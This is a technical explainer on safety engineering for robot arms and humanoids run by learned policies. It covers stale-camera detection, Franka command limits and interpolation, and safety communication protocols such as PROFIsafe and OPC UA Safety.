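*Blackout vs. Freeze* (Suh, Han and colleagues, 2026) tested two vision-language-action models, π0.5 and GR00T, on simulated tasks with a scene camera and a wrist camera, freezing one camera at a time. Success rates fell to between 5.8% and 9.3% when the scene camera was frozen from the start, and to between 0% and 3.6% when the wrist camera was. Black images were less harmful than frozen ones and are easier to detect, since a simple brightness test finds them.

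In tests by Suh and colleagues, the direction of the commands gave no early warning of a frozen wrist camera. They compared the direction of each commanded movement with the direction the policy chose when its cameras worked, using cosine similarity, which is 1 for the same direction and 0 for directions at right angles. The median was 0.99 to 1.00 during the first 20 steps, or about one second. By steps 50 to 79 it had fallen to between −0.10 and 0.07, so the movements were no longer related to the correct ones.

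In one set of tasks, GR00T exceeded a joint speed limit in 82% of runs with a frozen wrist camera, compared with 3.3% when that camera went black. A speed limit would therefore catch many of the frozen-camera failures, but probably only after the policy had been acting on an old image for some time. When π0.5 controlled a real arm to put a block in a bowl, it succeeded in all ten trials with working cameras, five of ten with a frozen scene camera and none with a frozen wrist camera. The five successes show that a robot can finish a task or two before anyone notices that its camera has failed.

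Stale data is sometimes harmless. In Joy's experiments, the planner received scene data that was half a second old, and the block's recorded position was 2.5 centimetres off. The gripper opened 8 centimetres wide, though, and all 30 runs succeeded. But at the bench, a hand moving at half a metre a second covers 25 centimetres in that half second.

The simplest test for a frozen camera compares each image with the one before. Sensor noise changes some pixels from frame to frame even when nothing moves, so two identical raw images are strong evidence of a fault. The test is weaker after video compression, which can remove the noise. It also misses a driver that replays a short loop of old frames, unless the software compares each image with many earlier ones.

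The robot's own movement offers another test. If the joint readings show that the arm has moved, a camera that can see the arm, or is attached to it, should show a different picture. Yu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *ActFovea*, built a monitor around this idea. From the joint readings and recent commands, it calculates where the gripper should appear in each image and how it should move, then looks for the gripper there. It also checks the image's timestamp, looks for signs that the picture lags behind the arm, and compares the picture with earlier ones in case an old frame has returned. The monitor combines the results into one number:

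risk = β × recent average mismatch + (1 − β) × current mismatch + penalties

The penalties cover a missing camera image, an estimated lag and errors in calibration. The fixed weight β sets how much the past counts. ActFovea tries to repair a short, steady delay by shifting the image towards where the gripper should be, and it checks the resulting chunk before using it. If old content persists, it stops the repairs and holds the arm still, sometimes after one small backward movement.

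Yu and colleagues tested the monitor with the policy π0 on 40 simulated tasks, running each task 50 times. When they froze both cameras, the unprotected policy failed in 97% of the 2,000 runs. With ActFovea, all 2,000 runs ended in a timely safe stop, and the arm executed an average of two more actions after detection, compared with 259 in a version without the hold. With working cameras, ActFovea did not reduce the policy's success rate, so false alarms can't have caused many failures.

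For comparison, Yu and colleagues tried a simpler rule that pauses the arm when images are too old or repeat. With frozen cameras, the rule held the arm still at 96.5% of its decisions, but they counted all 2,000 runs as unprotected failures because it never turned the pause into a final stop. The more important weakness in practice was that the rule kept pausing when images were only three frames late, and no run succeeded, compared with 76% for the unprotected policy and 86% with ActFovea.

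The perfect score comes from simulated runs with a simple fault, in which one frame repeats in both cameras until the run ends. Real faults may come and go or affect only one camera. Yu and colleagues also don't claim that the stop prevents collisions.

Stale feedback remains difficult to recognise when a robot is waiting for someone. Yu and colleagues point out that a nearly static image can mean either a legitimate pause or stale feedback. The arm is still while it holds out the bracket, so the monitor can't check the image for the arm's movement. If the camera freezes then, the policy could keep the arm waiting after a hand has arrived, or release the bracket after the hand has gone.

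Monitoring software can detect stale camera images by switching a small lamp in the camera's view on and off at irregular intervals. If the lamp in the picture doesn't change to match within a few frames, the picture is old, even if its timestamp is new. The test works even when nothing else in the scene is moving.

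## What do limits on speed, acceleration and jerk catch?

How far a setpoint may jump from the previous one depends on how quickly the joint can move. Robot makers describe this with limits on speed, acceleration and jerk. Acceleration is the rate at which speed changes, and jerk is the rate at which acceleration changes, which a passenger feels when a bus driver stamps on the brake. These limits catch sudden jumps very well but are nearly useless against a smooth movement to the wrong place.

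### The formulas and one joint's limits

Franka's controller works out acceleration and jerk from successive setpoints in the same way as speed. Franka Robotics' *libfranka*, the documentation for the company's C++ control library, gives the formulas:

- speed = (new position − previous position) / Δt
- acceleration = (new speed − previous speed) / Δt
- jerk = (new acceleration − previous acceleration) / Δt

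Here Δt is the time between setpoints, 0.001 seconds. Franka Robotics' *Control Interface Specification and Robot Limits* lists the limits for the Franka Research 3 arm. These are the values for joint 1, which turns the whole arm about its base:

| Quantity | Limit | Largest change allowed in one millisecond |
|---|---|---|
| Speed | 2.62 rad/s | Position may change by 0.00262 rad |
| Acceleration | 10 rad/s² | Speed may change by 0.01 rad/s |
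| Jerk | 5,000 rad/s³ | Acceleration may change by 5 rad/s² |

The speed limit equals 150 degrees a second. A setpoint that breaks any of the three limits aborts the motion immediately.

### Why raw policy output breaks the limits

Suppose joint 1 is at rest and the next setpoint is 6 microradians away. The formulas give a speed of 0.006 rad/s and an acceleration of 6 rad/s², both within the limits. But the acceleration has gone from 0 to 6 rad/s² in one millisecond, a jerk of 6,000 rad/s³, which exceeds the limit, so the arm stops.

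The largest jump the controller accepts from a joint at rest is 5 microradians. At a reach of 0.7 metres, that moves the gripper 3.5 micrometres, about a twentieth of the width of a human hair. If the joint then holds its new position, the limit on the jump falls to 2.5 microradians, because the formulas register an abrupt start in one sample and an equally abrupt stop in the next.

If a learned policy sends 20 actions a second to a joint moving at 0.5 rad/s, its targets are 0.025 radians apart, which is 5,000 times the largest jump. The policy therefore needs an interpolator.

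The interpolator has to build up speed gradually, because fifty equal steps of 0.0005 radians would take the joint from rest to 0.5 rad/s within a millisecond, an acceleration of 500 rad/s². Building up speed at the limits takes 52 milliseconds, slightly longer than the gap between two actions. The interpolator also has to smooth out changes in speed between one stretch and the next. A sudden change from 0.50 to 0.52 rad/s means an acceleration of 20 rad/s², twice the limit. Contributors to ros2_control (2026), an open-source framework for robot controllers, call this job "trajectory upscaling" and have compared several kinds of spline, or smooth curve, for it.

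Franka's library includes a low-pass filter that smooths commands, with a cutoff of 100 hertz, but Franka Robotics warns that it doesn't prevent violations of these limits. In its usual form, a filter with that cutoff passes on about 39% of a jump in the commanded position in the first millisecond. That raises the largest acceptable jump from 5 microradians to about 13.

### A repeated sample resembles a violent command

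The same sensitivity makes small communication faults look dramatic. Suppose joint 1 is turning steadily at 1 rad/s when the streaming process misses a deadline and sends the previous setpoint again:

| Time | Setpoint | Estimated speed | Estimated acceleration |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 ms | 0.101 rad | 1 rad/s | 0 |
| 2 ms | 0.101 rad (repeated) | 0 | −1,000 rad/s² |
| 3 ms | 0.103 rad | 2 rad/s | +2,000 rad/s² |
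| 4 ms | 0.104 rad | 1 rad/s | −1,000 rad/s² |

A single repeated sample implies a sudden stop at 100 times the permitted acceleration, followed by an even harder start. A lost packet has the same effect on any robot that fills the gap with the last value it received. Franka's controller extrapolates instead, which is exact only while the acceleration stays constant.

Breaking the acceleration limit produces an error called "joint_motion_generator_velocity_discontinuity", and breaking the jerk limit produces "joint_motion_generator_acceleration_discontinuity". An engineer can't tell from either name whether the policy or the network was at fault, but can check the log that the library attaches to the error. If the setpoints the program sent match those the controller received, the jump came from the program.

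Calculating jerk also magnifies tiny numerical errors, because the formulas divide by 0.001 three times. An error of one microradian in a single setpoint changes the estimated jerk by up to 3,000 rad/s³, more than half the limit. Rounding setpoints to the commonly used 32-bit floating-point numbers could add an apparent jerk of up to 950 rad/s³ near 2.9 radians, where those numbers are about 0.24 microradians apart.

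Franka Robotics' *CHANGELOG*, the library's release history, records a related problem with torque commands. Version 0.18.0 switched the robot's reported data to a less precise number format, which caused false errors about sudden jumps in torque. Version 0.20.0 restored the old format.

### How far a permitted command can move the arm

The limits also permit a good deal of violence. If a setpoint stream uses the full jerk and acceleration, joint 1 goes from rest to top speed in about a quarter of a second:

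time = 2.62 / 10 + 10 / 5,000 = 0.264 s

angle = 2.62 × 0.264 / 2 = 0.35 rad

At a reach of 0.7 metres, the gripper travels 0.24 metres in that time and reaches 1.8 metres a second. A person takes roughly as long to react to something they see, so the worker at the bench might not begin to pull back until the arm is at full speed. Braking at the same rate takes another 0.24 metres.

The jerk limit lets the joint go from zero to full acceleration in two milliseconds, so it adds only two milliseconds to the total time. In practice, it detects broken signals but does little to make motion gentle.

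The limits are also the same in both directions. Joint 1 can swing the bracket towards the worker's face as fast as it can swing it away, because the formulas don't include the worker's position. A planner that checks for collisions could make up for this, but a learned policy's commands usually don't pass through one. PickNik warns that any process that streams commands straight to one of its controllers bypasses the planner's collision checks, which leaves only the controller's own checks.

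The published limits do protect the robot against one kind of wrong destination, which is the end of a joint's own range. Near the end of the range, Franka reduces the permitted speed so that the joint has room to brake. For joint 1 moving towards its upper end, the formula is:

maximum speed = √(2 × 6.0 × (2.90 − angle)) − 0.66

This limit applies wherever it is below 2.62 rad/s. The joint may move at full speed up to an angle of about 2.0 radians, at 1.5 rad/s at 2.5 radians, and not at all beyond 2.86 radians. Similarly, PickNik's velocity controllers calculate in each cycle whether the hardest permitted braking would still stop every joint before its limit, and they stop the robot if it would not. The same calculation would work for a worker's hand if the controller had the distance to the hand.

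### Checking before and after the interpolator

An interpolator that respects the limits will turn almost any target into an acceptable movement. For example, the program from the previous section that confuses degrees with radians sets a mistaken target of 2 radians, which is 1.97 radians from joint 1's position. A good interpolator plans a smooth, one-second movement to that target, swinging the gripper through an arc of 1.4 metres. The robot controller receives about 1,000 setpoints, all of which pass its checks.

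The error is obvious in the raw targets. At 20 actions a second, a step of 1.97 radians means a speed of 39 rad/s, 15 times what the joint can do. So the policy's targets need their own check before they reach the interpolator:

largest step = maximum speed × time between actions = 2.62 × 0.05 = 0.13 rad

A stricter version takes the joint's current speed into account:

largest step = current speed × 0.05 + ½ × 10 × 0.05²

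This limit allows only 0.0125 radians from rest, but it can also reject valid commands. For example, a policy that presses a part into a socket may deliberately set its target beyond the surface so that the position error produces a force.

The check also has to come before any smoothing. A moving average that gives each new value a weight of 5% would shrink the first step from 1.97 radians to just under 0.1, which would pass the check. The later steps would be smaller still, so they would pass too, and the arm would make the whole movement.

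It would be a mistake to drop the later check in favour of the earlier one, because the interpolator and the network can introduce faults of their own. For example, a smooth curve through targets that rise and then level off may overshoot the last of them. The two checks catch different things:

| Fault | Check on raw targets | Check on the 1,000 Hz stream |
|---|---|---|
| Target in the wrong units | Usually catches it | Misses it, because the interpolator has smoothed the jump |
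| Interpolator makes a jump | Misses it | Catches it |
| Streaming process repeats a sample | Misses it | Catches it if the joint is moving |
| Smooth, slow movement to the wrong place | Misses it | Misses it |

Some interfaces move the interpolator into the robot, which leaves the user's program with only raw targets to check. Version 0.18.0 of Franka's library added an experimental mode for programs that send positions at a lower rate. According to Franka Robotics' *libfranka 0.18.0*, the controller assumes that the joint should come to rest at each target. Franka Robotics' *Class AsyncPositionControlHandler* lists two settings for this mode, the maximum joint speeds and a tolerance for reaching the goal, and neither limits how far away a target may be. A low maximum speed still helps, because at 0.5 rad/s the mistaken movement of 1.97 radians would take four seconds instead of one, which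 gives the worker time to step back.

Torque commands need even more care. An engineer can skip the interpolator and write a fast control loop that sends the robot torques instead of positions, pulling each joint towards the policy's latest target as a spring would. The only condition that Franka Robotics lists for torque commands is that the torque may not change by more than 1 newton-metre per millisecond, so the engineer's own program has to limit the speed and acceleration that the torque produces.

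### Clamping and rejecting

A check that finds an excessive value can clamp it to the limit or reject it. PickNik's velocity controllers clamp speeds and accelerations that are too high, and stop the robot only for more serious problems, such as a joint about to reach its limit.

Clamping has to preserve the direction of movement. Suppose a policy commands one joint to move at 4 rad/s and another at 1 rad/s, and both have a limit of 2 rad/s. Clamping each joint separately gives 2 and 1, which sends the gripper along a different path, perhaps through the worker's arm instead of around it. Halving both speeds gives 2 and 0.5, so the gripper follows the intended path more slowly. PickNik's controllers scale the joints together this way.

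The larger drawback of clamping is that it can hide a fault. If software clamps the mistaken 2-radian target to a step of 0.13 radians, the arm moves towards the wrong place at the maximum allowed speed. The next actions contain the same error and the software clamps them too, so the arm arrives after about 15 actions, or three quarters of a second. Each command was within the limits, so unless the software records the clamping, the log will show a normal movement.

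Rejecting the target avoids this, but the software must then send something else. It can't repeat the last accepted setpoint, because a joint moving at 1 rad/s would have to stop within a millisecond, as in the repeated-sample example. Instead, it has to generate its own braking movement, which at 10 rad/s² takes a tenth of a second and moves the gripper 3.5 centimetres.

As with joint angles, the software should clamp small excesses and reject large ones. It should also count how often it clamps. If a policy normally exceeds a limit once a minute and suddenly does so ten times a second, something has changed, even if every excess is small.

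Franka's library includes an optional rate limiter, which runs on the user's computer and reduces acceleration and jerk to permitted values before the command is sent. Franka Robotics presents it as a remedy for packet losses, to be used only with a signal that is already smooth, and recommends turning it off for the first tests of a new control loop. This is also good advice for learned policies, because the limiter would hide the jumps that the tests should reveal. Franka also warns that limiting a signal that has jumps can make the robot unstable. According to the documentation, the limiter is on by default, but Franka Robotics says that version 0.10.0 turned it off by default in September 2022, so engineers should set it explicitly. Franka also calls rate limiters "safe controllers" in the documentation, although they have no safety rating.

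Rejecting bad values can also fail, as it did on Qantas Flight 72 on 7 October 2008. *In-flight upset* (2011), the final report of the Australian Transport Safety Bureau (ATSB), describes how the Airbus A330 measured its angle of attack, the angle at which the wings meet the air, with three units. The flight control computers normally averaged the first two. If either differed too much from the other two units, the computers ignored it and used a remembered value for 1.2 seconds. One unit began to send false spikes, and when two came 1.2 seconds apart, the filter failed to block the second. The computers pitched the aircraft nose-down for less than two seconds, which threw almost everyone without a seat belt to the ceiling. At least 119 of the 315 people on board were injured, 12 of them seriously. Reviews and simulations had not revealed the fault, and it had not affected a flight path in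 any of the other 28 million hours flown by A330 and A340 aircraft. ATSB's *Safety issue* (2011) reports that Airbus then removed the 1.2-second memory and added a check for oscillating values, and that the new software rejects a faulty source for the rest of the flight.

A robot's software can have the same weakness if it rejects a bad target, holds the last good one for a fixed time and then resumes following the policy. After several rejections within a few seconds, the software should stop the arm and wait for a person to investigate.

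### Tighter limits for a particular task

The maker's limits describe what the arm can do, which is usually far more than a task requires. Handing over a bracket, for example, might need a gripper speed of no more than 0.25 metres a second. At a reach of 0.7 metres, that is 0.36 rad/s at joint 1, about a seventh of the joint's limit. If the designer also limits the joint's acceleration to 1 rad/s², a faulty command can move the gripper only 2.4 centimetres in the first 0.264 seconds, compared with 24 centimetres under the maker's limits.

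Tighter limits also catch smaller errors. At 0.36 rad/s, the largest permitted step between two actions is 0.018 radians. A false jump of 0.05 radians would pass the check based on the maker's limit but fail the tighter one.

Tighter limits also cause more false stops. A designer might record successful runs and set the limit at a value that only one action in 1,000 exceeds. At 20 actions a second, that limit would stop the robot every 50 seconds on average. Keeping false stops to one per eight-hour shift requires a limit that no more than one action in 576,000 exceeds. Confirming that rate with 95% confidence would take about 24 hours of recorded movement in which no action exceeds the limit, assuming that each action's chance of exceeding it is independent of the others. The result applies only to the policy and task in the recordings, so the designer would have to measure again after retraining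 the policy or switching to a heavier bracket.

Many of these false stops probably occur where one action chunk joins the next. If the robot executes five actions from each chunk, every fifth step runs between actions that come from different inferences. Suppose the old chunk moves joint 1 by 0.015 radians per action, and the new chunk, based on a newer image, corrects the path by 0.010 radians, or 7 millimetres at the gripper. The step at the join is then 0.025 radians, which exceeds the 0.018-radian limit even though the policy is working correctly.

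One remedy is to blend the chunks. For the actions where they overlap, the software moves gradually from the old plan to the new one. Spread over five actions, the correction adds 0.002 radians to each, and the resulting steps of 0.017 radians pass. However, blending would also spread out a genuine error. The software should therefore measure the correction before it blends, and apply a separate limit to it, for example 0.03 radians. (Large corrections that keep recurring may mean that the policy itself is failing.)

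The reaction can also be milder. If exceeding a task limit only slows the arm to a tenth of its speed for a second, a false alarm disrupts the task very little, so the designer can set a much tighter limit. The designer can then keep the full stop for values that the arm could not physically follow.

### Which of Franka's checks have a safety rating

None of the limits on commands described so far has a safety rating. Here they are next to the rated functions listed in Franka Robotics' *Operating Manual Franka Research 3* (2026):

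| Check | Rating |
|---|---|
| Position and speed of the flange, elbow, wrist and tool, with limits set by the user | PL d, Category 3 |
| Position and speed of each joint, with limits set by Franka | PL d, Category 3 |
| Standstill, and slowing down during a category 1 or 2 stop | PL d, Category 3 |
| Speed, acceleration, jerk and torque rate of incoming commands | None |
| Collision reflex and self-collision check in the control interface | None |
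| Rate limiter and low-pass filter in the user's program | None |

The rated functions include no limit on acceleration or jerk, apart from monitoring how the arm slows down during a stop. The collision reflex stops the arm when the estimated outside force exceeds a threshold. Franka states that this reflex conforms to no safety norm and exists only to help researchers develop and test their control programs.

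Franka Robotics' *Robot and interface specifications* explains that the limits for external commands are stricter than those in the arm's datasheet, so that a command doesn't violate the rated joint limits. An excessive speed command should therefore trigger the unrated check before the rated one. If the unrated check fails, the rated one can still stop the arm, but only after the arm has begun to move too fast.

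A rated speed limit for the tool would help against the quarter-second burst to full speed. If the limit were 0.25 metres a second, the gripper would exceed it after moving less than half a centimetre. It would travel further before it stopped, because the safety controller needs time to react and the arm needs time to brake, but the total distance would probably be much shorter than 24 centimetres.

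On many arms, though, a learned policy can't run with that protection switched on. The operating manual warns that on system versions before 5.10, the Franka Control Interface (FCI) can't move the robot while the user has set rated limits on the tool's speed or workspace. An older version of Franka's troubleshooting page explains that if a safety rule limits the speed to 0.2 metres a second, for example, the robot won't move because it can't guarantee that limit under external control. The page tells users to disable the safety function or delete the rule. Franka Robotics' *FR3 certification remarks* accordingly lists the safety functions as applying "with limitations for FCI Usage".

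Anyone who streamed a policy's setpoints to an arm running an older version of Franka's software had no rated tool speed limit or rated workspace boundary, though the emergency stop and Franka's own joint limits remained. Franka published the manual for version 5.10 in June 2026, and arms that have not been updated still lack both rated limits during streaming. An engineer who relies on a rated speed limit should check the version, then run a deliberately fast test movement, with nobody nearby, to confirm that the limit stops the arm while the policy's interface is in use.

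## What does a safety protocol over an untrusted network protect?

A safety controller can stop an arm only if its signals reach the arm. At the bench, wires might connect the emergency-stop button to a safety controller in a cabinet, which sends the arm's drives a signal that permits movement. Separate wiring for every such signal is expensive, so many machines send it over the same network as the setpoints. A safety protocol makes sharing the network acceptable because it detects nearly every error the network can introduce, though it does not detect a value that was already wrong when it was sent.

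### The black channel

The cables, switches and network software between two safety devices usually have no safety rating. *Industrial communication networks* (2024), the International Electrotechnical Commission (IEC) standard numbered IEC 61784-3, calls such a network a black channel. It defines a black channel as a communication system in which at least one element lacks evidence of design or validation under IEC 61508.

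Designers of a black-channel protocol assume that the network can do anything to a message, so they put all the error detection in the safety devices at the two ends. The network and its switches then don't need safety certification, and a factory can replace a switch without reassessing the network's safety. A faulty switch will cause more stops, but it should not cause a dangerous movement.

PROFIsafe is a protocol of this kind for the industrial networks PROFIBUS and PROFINET. Safety over EtherCAT (FSoE) usually runs over EtherCAT, a network common in robots. OPC UA Safety runs over OPC UA, a standard for exchanging data between machines from different manufacturers.

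### Eight transmission errors and their remedies

IEC names eight errors that a network can introduce. In these examples, the safety controller's message to the drives is either "run" or "stop":

| Error | Example | Main remedy |
|---|---|---|
| Corruption | Electrical interference turns "stop" into "run" | Checksum |
| Unintended repetition | A switch delivers an old "run" again | Sequence number |
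| Incorrect sequence | An older "run" arrives after a newer "stop" | Sequence number |
| Loss | "Stop" never arrives | Sequence number and time expectation |
| Unacceptable delay | "Stop" arrives a second late | Time expectation with feedback |
| Insertion | A message from an unexpected source appears in the stream | Sequence number and connection identity |
| Masquerade | An ordinary message looks like a safety message | Connection identity and checksum |
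| Wrong address | "Run" for the neighbouring bench arrives at this one | Connection identity |

The checksum is a number that the sender calculates from the message and attaches to it. The receiver repeats the calculation and compares the results. Adding up the values in the message would be too weak a check, because two flipped bits could cancel out if one added 8 to the total and the other subtracted 8. Safety protocols instead use a cyclic redundancy check (CRC), which divides the message by a fixed bit pattern and attaches the remainder. Walter (2025), in a lecture on Siemens industrial controllers, points out that a CRC does not protect against outdated or misdirected messages. Their bits are intact, so the remainder is correct.

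The time expectation is a watchdog in the receiver, but a watchdog alone does not detect a delay that grows slowly. Suppose the safety controller sends a message every 10 milliseconds and the receiver's timer runs out after 15 milliseconds without one. If each message takes 1 millisecond longer to arrive than the one before, the messages arrive 11 milliseconds apart and the timer never runs out. After 1,000 messages, the drives are acting on information that is a second old.

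In Walter's example, feedback solves this problem. The receiver acknowledges each message, and the sender creates the next one only after the acknowledgement arrives. If the receiver starts its timer when it sends the acknowledgement, and the next message arrives within 15 milliseconds, that message must be less than 15 milliseconds old. Timestamps could also work, but the two devices would need safely synchronised clocks.

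In OPC UA Safety, the receiver of the data starts the exchange, rather than the sender. According to the protocol's specification, OPC Foundation's *OPC 10000-15* (2024), the receiver sends a numbered request and the sender copies the number into its response. The receiver can therefore time the whole exchange with its own clock.

### One message through PROFIsafe

PROFIBUS's *PROFIsafe the solution* describes how a message travels from a safety controller to a safety device, in this case the drives of the arm:

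1. The controller writes its data, here a 1 for "run", and adds a control byte that keeps the two ends synchronised.
2. It calculates a CRC over the data, the control byte, the message's sequence number and the address of the connection.
3. It sends the data, the control byte and the CRC. The sequence number and address stay behind, because the drives have their own copies.
4. The network carries these bytes inside an ordinary message.
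5. The drives calculate the CRC from the received bytes and their own copies of the number and address. If the result matches, they accept the message, restart their watchdog and send an acknowledgement.

A repeated message fails in step 5 because the receiver's number has advanced, and a misdirected one fails because the address differs. PROFIBUS describes a 24-bit counter for PROFIsafe, which takes almost 47 hours to repeat at one message every 10 milliseconds. With a single bit that alternates between 0 and 1, an old message stored in a switch would match half the time.

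If the address is used to calculate the CRC but left out of the message, a receiver can accept a message that is both damaged and misdirected. Walter gives an example with a 16-bit CRC and two receivers, whose addresses are 0001 and 1156 in hexadecimal. When a message for one reaches the other, the difference between the addresses changes the expected CRC in a fixed way, and a particular set of flipped bits can cancel that change. In a simulation of all combinations of errors, the chance of this exceeded the 1 in 65,536 that engineers might expect from 16 bits. To counter this, according to Walter, PROFIsafe replaces the fixed address and plain counter in the calculation with a pseudo-random "monitoring number". The difference between two such numbers keeps changing, so no particular set of flipped bits can cancel it reliably.

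If someone unplugs the network cable, no valid message arrives and the watchdog in the drives expires. The drives then stop the arm without waiting for a command. When a communication error occurs, PROFIsafe also replaces the received values with fail-safe ones, which are all zeros. That is why "run" is 1 and "stop" is 0. A person usually has to acknowledge the error before the machine can restart, unlike with Franka's automatic error recovery.

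Safety over EtherCAT works similarly. Control Engineering's *Black-channel approach to functional safety*, written by a representative of the EtherCAT trade group, describes one watchdog for the ordinary network and another for the safety protocol, each typically set to 100 milliseconds. If the safety watchdog expires, the device enters its safe state, and the safety controller has to re-establish the connection.

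None of these watchdogs monitors the policy. If the policy computer crashes, the safety controller keeps sending "run" and the drives keep accepting it. Detecting the crash requires a heartbeat from the policy.

The timeout is also shorter than the longest possible delay. For OPC UA Safety, the OPC Foundation gives this limit:

longest communication delay = 2 × timeout + receiver's cycle time

In the worst case, someone presses the button just after the safety controller has prepared a "run" response, and that response arrives just before the timeout. The network then loses the next exchange, which uses up a second timeout, and the receiver needs one more cycle to detect it. With a 100-millisecond timeout and a 10-millisecond cycle, the total delay is 210 milliseconds, so an arm moving at 1 metre a second travels 21 centimetres before it begins to brake.

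The designer can shorten the timeout, but if it is shorter than the sum of the worst delays in the network and the two devices, the machine will make false stops. If the network needs up to 5 milliseconds in each direction and each device up to 10, the shortest timeout is 30 milliseconds. The longest communication delay is then 70 milliseconds, which corresponds to 7 centimetres of travel at 1 metre per second.

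### How often an error gets through

At SIL 3, a whole safety function may have a probability of dangerous failure of at most 10⁻⁷ per hour. PROFIBUS allows transmission 1% of that:

10⁻⁷ × 0.01 = 10⁻⁹ per hour

This equals one dangerous transmission error in a billion hours, or about 114,000 years. The remaining 99% is for the sensors, logic and drives.

OPC UA Safety reaches its figures from the other direction, starting with the errors in the network:

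undetected errors per hour = errors per hour × probability that the CRC misses an error

The OPC Foundation puts that probability at no more than 4 × 10⁻¹⁰, or 1 in 2.5 billion. This limit is slightly worse than chance, since a random 32-bit checksum would match about once in 4.3 billion tries. Walter cites work from 1988 showing that a CRC can sometimes be less reliable when fewer bits are flipped than when the message is completely scrambled, which engineers once assumed was the worst case. The OPC Foundation therefore calculated the probability for every relevant message length and error rate. At some lengths that the protocol doesn't support, the probability is several orders of magnitude higher, so a programmer who copies the CRC into another message format can't assume the same protection.

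The number of errors per hour might seem impossible to predict for an untrusted network, but the protocol imposes its own limit. If the receiver detects two errors too close together, it switches to fail-safe values until a person acknowledges the problem. The permitted interval determines the result:

| Minimum interval between detected errors | Errors per hour | Undetected errors per hour | Highest level allowed |
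|---|---|---|---|
| 6 minutes | 10 | 4 × 10⁻⁹ | SIL 2 |
| 60 minutes | 1 | 4 × 10⁻¹⁰ | SIL 3 |
| 600 minutes | 0.1 | 4 × 10⁻¹¹ | SIL 4 |

A network with more errors than this makes the machine practically unusable, but not more dangerous. If a SIL 2 or SIL 3 system needs an acknowledgement more than once a day, the OPC Foundation advises checking for interference, heavy traffic or a poor connection, and warns that skipping these checks is potentially unsafe.

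The failure probability in each row is 0.4% of the maximum allowed at its level. The figures are for one connection, so a safety function that uses two in series has twice the risk. But the network is rarely the largest source of risk. Most of the rated functions on Franka's arm have a failure probability of 4.8 × 10⁻⁸ per hour, which is 120 times the SIL 3 figure for a connection.

### A wrong value with a valid checksum

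These figures cover only what happens to a message between the two end devices. They exclude faults in the devices themselves and wrong values that the sender transmits correctly.

Suppose a policy runs two inferences a second and one in 10,000 produces a wrong but plausible action chunk. The policy would then send 0.72 wrong chunks an hour, and a safety protocol would deliver practically all of them intact. At the SIL 3 setting, there would be almost 2 billion wrong chunks for every undetected transmission error.

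The devices at both ends need a safety rating because the protocol's protection depends on their calculations. If a fault in the sender's memory changes "stop" to "run" before the sender calculates the CRC, the CRC will be correct for "run". If a fault in the receiver makes every comparison succeed, the receiver will accept damaged messages. Safety devices guard against such faults, for instance with two processors that check each other's results, but ordinary computers usually don't.

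The IEC therefore intends these protocols only for safety devices, and states that adding one to a standard device does not by itself make it a safety device. The OPC Foundation sets the same restriction and requires anyone who wants an exception, even for testing or debugging, to discuss it with an official assessment body.

An engineer could still install the protocol's software on a policy computer and send the setpoints through it. If the whole computer crashed, the receiver's watchdog would time out. But if only the policy crashed, the protocol software could keep sending the last setpoint with a new sequence number and a valid CRC each time, so a frozen value would look new. NaN would also pass, because the CRC is calculated from its 32 bits in the same way as for any other value. Erratic and confidently wrong setpoints would also arrive exactly as the policy produced them.

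OPC UA Safety includes one check on the meaning of the data. Both ends calculate a signature from the name and structure of the data format, so a receiver set up for coordinates in inches rejects a sender whose format is in metres. This detects a mismatch between the two configurations, but if both ends use the same format, it would not catch the program from the earlier example that sends degrees where the robot needs radians.

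Checksums and sequence numbers don't count as a safety function, but they are still worth adding to a stream of setpoints because they help engineers tell network faults from policy faults.

A safety protocol also does not replace protection against attackers. A CRC contains no secret key, and the OPC Foundation publishes both the bit pattern and sample code for calculating it, so an attacker with access to the network could construct a message with a valid CRC. Control Engineering's suggestion that the black-channel approach would detect even intentional tampering therefore goes too far. IEC 61784-3 explicitly excludes security, and the OPC Foundation requires a separate threat analysis of the finished system.

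### Which signals use the protocol

Walter's lecture separates the useful functions of a machine from its safety functions. For robots, path planning is in the first group, while safe limits on speed, position and force are in the second. The network traffic usually follows the same division:

| Signal | Usual route | Sensible value if communication fails |
|---|---|---|
| Emergency stop | Safety protocol or separate wires | Stop |
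| Enabling switch, which a person must hold for the arm to move | Safety protocol or separate wires | No movement |
| Operating mode | Safety protocol or separate wires | The most restricted mode |
| Selected speed limit | Safety protocol or separate wires | The lowest limit |
| Joint setpoints | Ordinary network data | None that is always safe |

Setpoints would fit in a PROFIsafe message, which can carry 123 bytes, because seven joint angles take up only 28. Apart from the unrated sender, the difficulty is the effect of a zero value, shown in the last column. A zero in the emergency-stop signal stops the arm, but a zero in a joint setpoint sends the joint to angle zero.

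The speed limit shows how the two kinds of traffic work together. When a laser scanner detects the worker, the safety controller sends a signal that selects a limit of, say, 0.25 metres a second. The limit is already stored in the arm's safety settings, and PROFIsafe has a separate checksum for such settings. If the policy then commands 1 metre a second, the setpoints travel as ordinary data and the arm begins to obey them, but the rated speed monitor stops the arm.

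Both kinds of data can share one cable. Dexterity chose this arrangement for Mech, a two-armed robot that handles heavy packages inside trailers, according to Robotics 24/7's *How Beckhoff Automation’s EtherCAT and controllers power Dexterity’s Mech ‘superhumanoid’ robot*.

The safety controller can also report its status to the policy computer over the ordinary network. The policy can then slow the robot as soon as a lower speed limit applies, which avoids a needless stop. The safety controller can accept a request from the policy computer to stop or slow down, since a mistaken request only delays the work. But it shouldn't raise a speed limit or cancel a stop at the policy computer's request.

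### A documented example: Digit

Digit is a two-legged robot from Agility Robotics that moves containers in warehouses and factories. NVIDIA's *Humanoid Robot ‘Digit’ Powered by Whole-Body Control Foundation Model* (2026) describes Digit as running on a whole-body control foundation model, a large neural network that coordinates the robot's movements.

In March 2025, Agility Robotics announced an onboard safety controller for Digit with functions at PL d, a category 1 stop, and emergency-stop buttons on the robot and on a wireless control pendant. The company also added Safety over EtherCAT. Its examples of what the protocol carries include emergency-stop signals and sensor feedback, but not joint commands.

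Agility Robotics' *Built for the Real World* explains why the company moved Digit's safety controller onto the robot. In an earlier version, the controller was external, and communication problems could make the robot fall over. A safety protocol normally responds to a lost connection by forcing a safe state, but cutting the power is not safe for a robot that has to balance. Digit can now make a category 1 stop instead, even when communication fails.

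Agility Robotics also writes that the safety controller can step in if the main control system "made a bad decision". That is plausible if the decision causes something the controller monitors, such as excessive speed, or if a person presses the stop button. A smooth movement that puts a container down on someone's foot might not set off the monitoring or lead anyone to press the button. The company concluded that these measures were not enough to guarantee the safety of people nearby, and it has kept every Digit at customer sites behind physical barriers.

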